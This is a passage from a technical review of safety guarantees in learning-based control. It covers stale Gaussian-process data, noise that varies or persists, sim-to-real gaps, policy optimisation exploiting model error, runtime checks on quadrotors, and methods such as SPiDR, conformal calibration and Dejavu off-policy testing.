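New data correct the model slowly if the old data stay in it. After ten new observations at $u = 1$, the predicted drop is 0.991°C and the error is 9.5 standard deviations. After 900, the predicted drop is 0.91°C and the error is 3.2 standard deviations. If the engineers had discarded the old data, ten new observations would have given a prediction near 0.90°C with a realistic standard deviation of 0.03°C.

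Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, call this the stale data problem. They consider a plant that changes between episodes, with dynamics $f_n$ in episode $n$, and a GP that keeps the data from episode $m$ onwards. With high probability, each component of the model's error satisfies

$$|f_n(z)-\mu(z)| \le \beta\,\sigma(z) + \xi\sum_{s=m}^{n-1}\lVert f_{s+1}-f_s\rVert_k .$$

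The sum measures, in the RKHS norm, how much the plant has changed since the oldest data in the model was collected. This term doesn't shrink when the standard deviation does, and its coefficient $\xi$ grows as the model keeps data from more episodes.

The theorem identifies what the usual bound leaves out, but it doesn't provide a practical margin. In the 10% example, if the kernel allows only straight lines through zero and all 100 observations come from a single episode, the extra term is about 43°C, while the actual error is 0.1°C. An engineer would also have to know how much the plant had changed.

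Iten and colleagues therefore limit the age of the data. One version of their algorithm deletes all data at fixed intervals, and another keeps only the most recent episodes. In a simulation with a GP model, they gradually halved the maximum torque available to swing up a pendulum. A version that kept all the data never adapted, while both versions that discarded old data recovered.

The same pattern appeared in an experiment that used neural networks instead of a GP on a real remote-controlled car with a gradually weakening throttle. After 30 episodes, the version that kept all the data could no longer complete a parking manoeuvre, but the version that periodically deleted its data could.

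These tests are good evidence that old data bias a model, but they measured reward, not coverage or constraint violations. The algorithm also seeks out uncertain states to learn about them, whereas a safety margin keeps the system away from them. A short memory discards so much data that the GP's variance becomes large, and the user has to choose the memory's length in advance.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) suggests including time as an input to the GP for plants that change slowly, so that the variance grows as the data age. With a squared-exponential kernel, even unlimited observations from one moment leave the posterior standard deviation at 80% of its prior value one length scale later. But if engineers fit the length scale to data gathered while the plant was not changing, the fit will favour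 a very long one, and the variance will again be too small when the plant does change.

Errors from a changed plant also persist from one step to the next. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees (2026)* describes this in a simulation with gradually drifting dynamics, where the predictions are biased in the same way over the whole planning horizon. In the 10% example, if earlier errors carry over unchanged, six steps at $u = 1$ would leave the temperature 0.6°C above the prediction.

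### Noise that varies or persists

A standard GP uses the same noise variance for all inputs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in half of the data and 0.5 in the other half, the fitted value will be about 0.36 everywhere. A margin of three fitted standard deviations is only 2.2 true standard deviations in the noisy half, so the probability of exceeding it there is 1.5% instead of 0.13%.

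Lau and colleagues list uneven noise and heavy tails as common ways in which real data violate the Gaussian assumption. Heavy tails matter most for rare failures. A Gaussian error exceeds 3.4 standard deviations in about 0.03% of cases, the target for each constraint in the lutein study. If the error instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, it exceeds that threshold in 0.5% of cases.

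Noise that persists through a run makes the fitted model overconfident, because the GP treats the noise in each measurement as independent. Suppose a GP averages 192 observations of the same quantity, six from each of 32 runs, and all the noise comes from an offset that stays constant within a run. The data then contain only 32 independent values, so the GP's standard deviation is too small by a factor of about 2.4.

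Persistent noise also makes simulated rollouts too narrow. In the reactor that Li and Lee simulated, the feed concentration follows a random walk, so each random change adds to all the earlier ones. If such a disturbance acts directly on a state that retains its earlier deviations, the state's standard deviation after six steps is 9.5 times that of a single random change. Independent noise of the same size would give a factor of 2.4.

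Li and Lee's GP learns the total cost of each run, so its data already include the average effect of these disturbances, but its latent standard deviation leaves out the variation from one run to the next.

### Data from a simulator

Suppose a simulator has a control response of 1 and the plant has a response of 0.9. A GP trained on the simulator is then wrong about the plant by 0.1 at $u = 1$, as in the 10% example. Simulated data are easy to generate, and a million observations at that setting, with the same noise as before, reduce the latent standard deviation to 0.0001. The error is then 1,000 standard deviations.

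Engineers often vary a simulator's parameters at random to allow for such errors. Suppose the response varies uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2 from run to run. The GP treats this variation as noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 at $u = 1$, unless the response is one of its inputs. Its predictive interval for one step then contains the plant's response. Over several steps, however, this is another case of a missing input, because the plant's response is too low at every step.

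### How policy optimization exploits model error

Training searches for policies that score well on the model, and a policy can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates its performance. Training can therefore favor policies that benefit from the model's errors, so even small errors can matter, though they might be harmless if the policy encountered them at random. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, call the result model biasing, in which a policy controls the model well but performs poorly on the real system.

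Choosing the policy that scores highest on the model is enough by itself to make the variance too small. Suppose that 100 policies are equally good on the real system, and that the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be too high by 2.5 on average, or by 3.2 with 1,000 policies. A training run compares far more policies than this, although their errors are not independent.

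In the 10% example, the optimiser chooses the action where the model's error is largest. Suppose the reactor is at 98°C and has a limit of 100°C. In the next step, production heats it by $p$ degrees and, according to the model, cooling removes $u$ degrees, where $u$ is at most 1. The policy should produce as much as possible while keeping the predicted temperature three standard deviations, or 0.03°C, below the limit.

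On the model, the best choice is full cooling and $p = 2.97$, with a predicted temperature of 99.97°C. On the plant, cooling removes only 0.9°C, and the temperature reaches 100.07°C. The optimiser selects full cooling because the model overestimates its effect. A policy with no cooling would have been safe, because the model has no error at $u = 0$, but it would have produced a third less.

An error in the other direction would have done no harm. If the plant's response had risen by 10%, the same policy would have reached only 99.87°C.

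A variance penalty can prevent this kind of exploitation where the error comes from a lack of data, because the variance is high there and a large enough penalty cancels the false gain. This is probably why Chan and colleagues' polymerisation controller worked reliably only with its variance term.

When the model is wrong despite dense data, the penalty can push the policy towards larger errors. Suppose the old data are dense at $u = 1$, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and sparse at $u = 0.3$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The real errors are 0.1 at $u = 1$ and 0.03 at $u = 0.3$, so the interval is far too narrow at $u = 1$ and adequate at $u = 0.3$. The penalty still favours $u = 1$ because the standard deviation is smaller there, and a larger weight strengthens this effect.

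Li and Lee combine a variance penalty with a direct test. After each round of training, they run the new policy and keep it only if its average tracking error is no larger than that of the best policy so far. This test can expose a policy that the model overrates, whatever the cause of the model's error, but only if the policy runs on the real system, and Li and Lee ran theirs in a simulation.

### Checking the model during operation

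Measurements taken while a policy runs on the real system can contradict the model. Fisac and colleagues built a controller that detects such contradictions and responds by becoming more cautious. Their quadrotor model combines known dynamics with an unknown disturbance $d(x)$ that depends on the state. A GP trained on flight data gives a 95% interval for the disturbance at each state.

The method then assumes that the disturbance can take any value in the interval. For every state, it computes a safety value $V(x)$, which describes how far the best possible control can keep the vehicle from its limits under the worst disturbance. A learning algorithm can apply any control inside the safe set, where $V$ is positive, and a safety controller takes over at the edge.

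Fisac and colleagues prove that this protection holds even if the interval is wrong at some states, provided it contains the real disturbance at all states where $V$ equals some level $\alpha \ge 0$. These states lie between the vehicle and the danger. If the vehicle is at a state with $V \ge \alpha$, the safety controller can then keep it in that region forever.

Calculating the probability that such a layer exists is too slow to do in flight, so the experiments used a simpler check of the current state. As measurements arrive, the program updates the GP's mean and calculates the probability $\lambda$ that the disturbance at the current state still lies in the old interval. $\lambda$ starts at 95%. If it falls below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over until $\lambda$ recovers.

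In the experiments, the check kept the old standard deviation and updated only the mean. $\lambda$ falls to 83% if the mean shifts by one standard deviation and to 48% if it shifts by two. The warning therefore comes entirely from the measured values, which the variance does not depend on.

In one test, a real quadrotor had to follow a path that repeatedly took it close to the floor. The program started with a cautious fixed limit on the disturbance. After ten seconds of flight, it replaced that limit with a GP interval, which was too narrow and made the safe set too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new interval, and the check repeatedly kept it away from the floor. A second GP, fitted to 20 seconds of data, gave a smaller safe set, and the check did not intervene again.

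In another test, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor during the flight. It blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. The quadrotor hit the floor several times without the check, but with the check it detected the disturbance and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

The fan test is convincing evidence that measurements can reveal a change nobody had modelled. It doesn't test a GP interval, because the disturbance limit was fixed at ±2 m/s² throughout. The check also guarantees only that, at the current state, the safety controller will maintain or increase $V$ with probability at least $\lambda$.

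### What such a check catches too late

The fan's effect was detectable early because it increased gradually towards the floor. If the airflow had started abruptly just above the floor, the quadrotor would have had no measurements that contradicted its model until it was already in danger. A higher threshold for $\lambda$ makes the controller react to smaller deviations, but it also causes more unnecessary interventions and can't help before there is a deviation to measure.

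Old data can also delay the alarm. In the 10% example, the prediction is wrong by ten standard deviations from the start, but ten new observations move the GP's mean by only 0.9 standard deviations, which leaves $\lambda$ at 85%. With a threshold of 50%, the alarm comes after about 25 observations. In a process like the lutein reactor, with six steps per batch, that would be in the fifth batch. Averaging only the latest prediction errors would be faster, because the average of ten new observations lies about three of its own standard deviations from the prediction.

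A weaker control response can stay hidden until an emergency. Fisac and colleagues assume that the disturbance doesn't depend on the control action, although they say their theory could do without this assumption. Suppose a quadrotor's full thrust is twice its weight. If it loses 10% of its thrust, the missing acceleration is about 1 m/s² while it hovers and about 2 m/s² at full thrust. With a disturbance interval of ±1.5 m/s², the error stays inside the interval during hovering and leaves it only when the safety controller commands full thrust to avoid the floor.

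A check also needs a safe action to fall back on. The quadrotor could climb away from the fan. In a fed-batch reactor, the operator can't quickly remove biomass that has already grown, so a warning on the fifth day may come too late for any available control to keep the biomass below its limit.

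## What can data from the real system add?

A check during operation reacts to a wrong model only after the policy is in control. Engineers can also use plant data before deployment, to set the margin or to decide whether to deploy a policy. The methods differ in how wrong the model can be before their guarantee fails.

### A penalty where simulators disagree

*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) starts from domain randomization, the common practice of training one policy on many simulators whose parameters, such as mass or friction, vary at random. The paper's constraint limits the expected discounted cost. A collision might count as a cost, and later costs count for less.

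A policy that meets this limit on average over the simulators can still exceed it on the plant. As and colleagues prove that

$$C_{\text{plant}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_\xi(x,u)\right],$$

where $C_\xi$ is the expected cost in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L_C$ limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the state. $D_\xi$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's next state and the plant's. If neither is random, this is simply the distance between the two next states.

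Training adds a penalty to the cost at every state and action. The safety theorem requires this penalty to be at least $\gamma L_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest distance between any of the simulators and the plant. If a policy then keeps the penalised cost below the limit in simulation, its real cost is also below the limit. This holds even if the simulators are badly wrong, but calculating a large enough penalty requires knowing the plant.

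SPiDR therefore uses $\lambda\,v(x,u)$ as a substitute. It gives the same state and action to several randomized simulators, and $v$ is the variance of their next states, summed over the state components. The user chooses the weight $\lambda$.

Like a GP's posterior variance, this disagreement can be small where the model is wrong. For example, simulators of the plant whose cooling response is 0.9 might have responses between 0.8 and 1.2. At full cooling, the variance of their predictions is 0.013, and the simulator farthest from the plant is off by 0.3°C. If an overconfident engineer narrows the range to between 0.95 and 1.05, the variance falls by a factor of 16 but the largest error only halves, so the same weight gives a penalty that is far too small.

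As and colleagues also prove a bound on the largest distance. The bound contains a multiple of $v$, terms that shrink as the number of simulators grows, and a term proportional to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the distance between the plant and the average of the randomized simulators. More simulation can't reduce $\varepsilon$. Because the proof assumes a minimum spread of the simulated next states everywhere, a large enough $\lambda$ could cover this term as well. But choosing that $\lambda$ requires knowing how wrong the simulators are.

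On hardware, SPiDR's policies met the cost limits for both a remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot (ten trials). The Go1's cost was the number of time steps in which any joint came close to the end of its range. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the limits in simulation but far exceeded them on both robots.

As and colleagues also used the race car to compare the disagreement penalty with a constant margin, which the GP studies did not do. They trained policies without the penalty but with a stricter cost limit, which they point out amounts to the same penalty in every state. This reduced the real cost, but not enough to satisfy the original limit. The result favours a margin that varies with the state, but it isn't conclusive, because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the strictest limit, zero.

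These experiments used data from the real system to set the weight $\lambda$. The recommended procedure starts with a large $\lambda$ and lowers it in steps, running each resulting policy on the real robot, until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the first value is large enough, the first policy is safe, and the later trials only recover lost performance. But choosing that value requires prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy, so "zero-shot" safety depends on the engineer's judgement.

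In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) also make the agent robust before transfer and prove that the transfer is safe under an assumption they call mild.

### Measuring the gap

An engineer could measure the gap between the model and the real system instead of inferring it from disagreement. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) measure the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed, random simulator that stands in for the real system. They leave measurements on a real system to future work.

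For each state component $i$, they look for a function $G_i$ that satisfies

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat f_i(x,u)] - f_i(x,u)\right| \le G_i(x,u),$$

where $f$ is the model's next state and $\hat f$ is the simulator's. The method works as follows:

- It covers the state space with sample points, so that every state lies within a distance $r$ of one of them. The set of possible inputs is finite.
- From each sample point and with each input, it runs the simulator for one step many times and averages the results.
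- It fits a simple function $g_i$ that is as low as possible but exceeds the measured gap, plus a tolerance for sampling error, at every sample point.
- It adds $L_i\,r$ to cover the states in between, where $L_i$ combines limits on the slopes of the model, the simulator and $g_i$, and a second tolerance for sampling error.

The result is $G_i = g_i + L_i\,r + \delta_i$, and a controller can treat the gap as a disturbance of at most $G_i$. The method needs the slope limits and an upper limit on the variance of the simulator's next state. Chebyshev's inequality turns the variance limit into a probability that the averages are accurate enough.

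In simulations of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, a controller built on an earlier gap function that ignored randomness hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. On a simulated pendulum, the new controller kept the average of 1,000 runs within the limits, while the earlier one broke them.

The collision-free runs are better evidence of safety than the theorem. Sangeerth and colleagues report that the bound for the TurtleBot holds with a probability of 95.95%, but their formula gives 57% with their published variance limits. The published bound on position is also about 0.11 m per step, although the robot can travel at most 0.01 m in that time. No controller could keep the robot on course against a disturbance of that size at every step, so the bound can't explain the absence of collisions.

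The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one pair of state and input at a time and doesn't divide the risk among the pairs. Like a pointwise GP interval, the bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold with the stated probability over a whole trajectory, which passes through many states. The bound also covers only the expected next state, which can be safe even when every run crashes. If half of the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right wall, the average path is still down the middle.

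On the real system, the method would need about 2 trillion one-step experiments. With $r = 0.017$, covering the TurtleBot's states takes at least 4.9 million points, and each point needs 441 inputs repeated 1,000 times each. Many of those experiments would have to start next to an obstacle. The total is hard to reconcile with the reported 8.7 hours of data collection, so the actual grid was probably coarser.

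A policy certified in simulation can still fail when it is deployed or tested in a more detailed simulator. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a policy for a small region of starting states, verify it on simulated runs, then enlarge the region and repeat. They certify with 99% confidence that at most 1% of simulated runs violate a constraint or fall short of a promised reward. Before they enlarged the region, one verified policy failed to stabilise a pole on a cart when deployed, and two verified quadrotor policies failed in a more detailed simulator. The final policies did well on real hardware, including in the wind from a large fan, but Curcio and colleagues measured tracking error and completion time there and did not report violation rates.

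### Rescaling the GP's intervals

A GP's intervals are easier to correct, because an engineer can compare them with plant data that wasn't used to fit the GP. Conformal prediction is a standard way to make this correction, and its guarantee doesn't require a correct kernel or an RKHS norm.

Suppose the engineer holds back $m$ observations from the plant. For each of them, a program calculates the error in predicted standard deviations,

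$$r_i = \frac{|y_i-\mu(z_i)|}{\sigma(z_i)},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the full predictive standard deviation, including noise. It sorts these scores and takes the one with rank $k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the new multiplier $q$. The rescaled interval is $\mu(z) \pm q\,\sigma(z)$. With 99 observations and a target of 95%, $q$ is the 95th smallest score.

The guarantee requires the new observation to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among all $m+1$ scores, so it is at most $q$ with probability at least $k/(m+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

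In the weakened-cooling example, the GP's error at full cooling and the measurement noise are both 0.1°C. Held-out data from the weakened plant raise the multiplier needed for 95% coverage from about 2.0 to 2.6. The prediction is still wrong, but the interval is now wide enough to contain 95% of the measured drops.

This 95% is an average over possible sets of held-out data and over inputs. With 99 observations, the actual coverage varies by about two percentage points from set to set. The interval can almost always miss a sharp peak even when coverage averaged over inputs is 95%.

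The guarantee weakens when a new policy visits states unlike those in the held-out data. Suppose those data come from a cautious policy with a cooling level of 0.3, where the GP's prediction is wrong by 0.03°C. The calibrated interval then extends 0.20°C on either side of the prediction. If a new policy uses full cooling, where the prediction is wrong by 0.1°C, an interval of the same width covers only 85% of the measured drops. If the noise were 0.02°C instead of 0.1°C, the calibrated interval would be narrower and coverage would fall to 3%.

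In general, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Nobody knows that distance for a policy that has never run on the plant. The new scores are also likely to be worse than the old ones, because optimization exploits the model's errors, as it did in Chan and colleagues' reactor start-ups.

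A separate problem is that errors at different time steps can depend on each other. If fast-growing algae push all six errors of a lutein batch in the same direction, those errors are not exchangeable with the errors of a new batch.

The remedy is to calibrate with whole runs. The program computes one score for each held-out run, the largest standardised error over all time steps and state components, and uses these scores to set $q$. The band then contains an entire new run with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When the band contains the run and lies within the constraints, the run satisfies them at every step, as a certificate requires.

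This takes at least 19 runs for a target of 95% and 999 for 99.9%. At six days per batch, 999 batches would take more than 16 years. The runs also have to use the policy being certified, so someone has to run the plant with it before knowing whether it is safe. If the wider band shows that the policy needs a larger margin, the engineer has to retrain it and then repeat the calibration with the new policy.

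### Choosing among policies with a GP of their real scores

In *SafeAPT*, Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) use a GP to predict the safety score of a whole policy. They first create a large collection of policies in simulation and score each one by its worst result over a range of simulated conditions. These scores form the GP's prior mean, and each trial on the real robot then updates the GP. They consider only policies whose predicted score minus $\kappa$ standard deviations is above the safety limit.

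Here the variance describes the real system because the observations come from it. Each trial reduces the influence of a simulator that overrates every policy. But before the first trial, and for policies unlike any tried so far, the prediction is still the simulator's score, and the margin depends on the kernel. Kaushik and colleagues accordingly describe the method as minimising safety violations, which is a weaker claim than ruling them out.

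### Testing a policy without running it

Tangri and Calliess avoid running an untested policy on the plant. Their method, Dejavu, requires a baseline policy already known to be safe, such as the current controller. The engineer trains a candidate policy in simulation and then freezes it. Dejavu then estimates the candidate's expected cost on the plant from runs of the baseline.

The estimate uses importance weighting. Each step of a baseline run gets a weight,

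$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(u_i\mid x_i)}{\pi(u_i\mid x_i)},$$

which compares how likely the candidate $\tilde\pi$ and the baseline $\pi$ were to choose the actions taken so far. The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the plant responds, but the plant is the same for both policies, so those factors cancel. The expected discounted cost of the candidate is therefore equal to the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t \rho_{0:t}\,c_t$ over baseline runs, where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. No model of the plant appears in this formula.

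For example, suppose a process has a single step, and full cooling leads to a violation 2% of the time and half cooling 10%. The baseline chooses each with probability 0.5, and the candidate chooses full cooling with probability 0.8. Runs with full cooling get a weight of 1.6 and runs with half cooling a weight of 0.4. The weighted violation rate is $0.5 \times 0.02 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.4 = 3.6\%$, which equals the candidate's violation rate.

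The weights multiply over successive steps, so after six steps in this example they could range from 0.004 to 17, and a few runs with large weights would dominate the average. Dejavu therefore clips each cumulative weight at about 2.7. Training also penalises candidates for moving far from the baseline. The theorem assumes that no weight reaches the clipping limit, because clipping can only lower the estimated cost.

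### A bound that allows repeated checking

An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. If an operator checks it after every few runs and stops as soon as the result looks good, the chance that the bound is wrong rises above 5%. Dejavu uses a bound that is valid at every sample size at once.

The idea is a bet against the claim that the candidate is unsafe. Let $Y_i$ be the weighted cost of run $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the cost limit on the same scale. A gambler starts with a capital of 1, and each run multiplies it by

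$$1+\lambda_i\,(m-Y_i),$$

where the gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing the run. If the true mean is $m$ or more, the bet is fair at best. By Ville's inequality, the capital then ever reaches $1/\alpha$ with a probability of at most $\alpha$. If it does reach $1/\alpha$, the test accepts the candidate as safe.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the capital has to reach 20. If the scaled limit is 0.1 and the gambler always places the largest stake Dejavu allows, each run with zero cost raises the capital by 5.6%. At that rate, 56 such runs are enough. One run with the maximum cost would halve the capital.

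The bound holds only if nobody trained or selected the candidate on runs from the current baseline.

### Many deployments on one error budget

A candidate that passes becomes the new baseline, and the process can repeat indefinitely. If each test had a 5% chance of accepting an unsafe policy, the guarantee for the whole sequence would soon be worthless. Tangri and Calliess limit the chance of accepting an unsafe policy to 7.5% across all tests, and allow another 2.5% for the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe.

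A share of the 7.5% becomes available with each new baseline: one half for the initial policy, then a sixth, a twelfth and so on, which add up to one. With the initial baseline, the first candidate is tested at 1.9%. If it fails, an equal amount is left for later candidates, which can reuse the same runs.

When a candidate passes, its share of the allowed risk moves to the next test. This is valid because only unsafe candidates can be falsely accepted, so until the first false acceptance, every accepted candidate was safe and used none of its share. If the first candidate passes, the second is tested at 2.7%, and if candidates keep passing, the level approaches 4.8% instead of shrinking to zero. The theorem then guarantees, with a probability of at least 90%, that all the policies ever deployed meet the cost limit.

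### Results and the clipping problem

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks with 20 random seeds each. The "plant" was another simulator with altered physics, such as motors 10% to 30% stronger than in training. The table's last two columns concern clipping. The average retained weight would be 1 if no weight reached the clip. The last column gives the most that clipping could lower the estimated cost if the average retained weight applied at every step.

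| Benchmark | Each step costs 1 if the agent is | Cost limit | Plant steps used, average | Retained weight | Possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 | 20 |
| PointGoal | in a hazard or by a wall | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 | 8 |
| IcyLake | on an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 | 1.3 |

Dejavu stayed within its permitted failure rate on all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement, an older method based on importance weighting, was also safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. Constrained policy optimization, which learns directly on the plant, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

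SPiDR was also safe but got less reward. It nominally used no plant data, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty weight for each benchmark by deploying policies on three versions of the plant for every value they tried.

The retained weights show that the theorem's assumption about the clip did not hold in these tests. On HalfCheetahVelocity, clipping could make the cost estimate too low by as much as four times the cost limit, if all the clipped weight fell on steps with the maximum cost. The actual error was probably much smaller, since the deployed policies were safe when tested separately. But the evidence of safety on this benchmark comes from those tests, not from the theorem.

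### What the candidate and the plant must be like

The weights are useful only if the baseline sometimes takes the actions that the candidate prefers. A deterministic baseline never takes those actions where the two policies differ. Mowbray and colleagues removed the randomness from their policy before testing it, so an operator who wanted to use it as a baseline would have to add some back.

Even with random policies, the candidate can't differ much. Suppose both policies draw one control input at each step from Gaussians with the same spread, and the candidate's mean is half a standard deviation higher. By the sixth step, clipping removes about a fifth of the weight. A shift of 0.04 standard deviations has the same effect over 1,000 steps. Large improvements therefore require a long series of small ones, each tested separately.

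The tests also need a lot of data. On the benchmarks, the series of tests used 8,000 to 9,600 runs on average. If each run were a six-day batch in a single reactor, 8,000 runs would take 131 years. A large fleet, or a process that takes seconds, could complete them much sooner.

Dejavu limits expected cost, which does not directly limit the chance of a violation. An operator could make it do so by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation in a run and 0 to everything else, without discounting. The expected cost is then the probability that a run contains a violation. With the same clip and stakes, Dejavu would need about 16,300 baseline runs to show with 95% confidence that this probability is below 0.1% for the candidate, even if none of those runs contained a violation. Testing the candidate directly takes less than a fifth as many, 2,995 runs without a violation, but with Dejavu only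 the safe baseline operates the plant during the test.

Finally, the proof assumes independent runs on a plant that does not change. If deposits build up in a cooling pipe after the test, the accepted policy may no longer be safe, so the operator would still need a check while the plant runs.

### How the methods compare

The table starts with the methods that rely most on the model.

| Method | Main assumptions | Plant data needed | What it guarantees |
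|---|---|---|---|
| SPiDR | the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true gap | none in the theorem; trials of new policies to tune the weight | expected cost below a limit |
| Simulation-gap functions | slope and variance limits are correct; the detailed simulator matches the plant | none so far; about 2 trillion one-step experiments at the TurtleBot's settings | the expected next state is within a known distance of the model's prediction, for one state and input at a time |
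| SafeAPT | the GP's prior is right, including the simulated scores | a real trial of each policy it selects | a lower bound on a policy's safety score, under the GP |
| Conformal prediction, single steps | new steps are exchangeable with held-out steps | at least 19 steps for 95% | the next measurement lies in the interval, on average over inputs |
| Conformal prediction, whole runs | same policy, plant and starting conditions | at least 19 runs of the new policy for 95%, or 999 for 99.9% | the whole run stays inside the band |
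| Dejavu | safe, random baseline; overlapping actions; weights below the clip; unchanged plant | thousands of runs of the baseline | expected cost below a limit for every policy deployed |
| Direct test | independent runs; unchanged plant | 2,995 clean runs of the new policy for 99.9% at 95% confidence | all constraints hold throughout a run with the stated probability |

An engineer can also combine these methods, because Dejavu accepts candidates from any source and so could test ones trained on a GP with a variance-based margin. The further a candidate's expected cost is below the limit, the fewer runs the test needs. When random variation in the weighted costs dominates, doubling that distance cuts the number of runs to about a quarter. A larger margin in training could therefore help a candidate pass sooner. If the GP's variance were too small, the test would reject more candidates but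 would still be valid.
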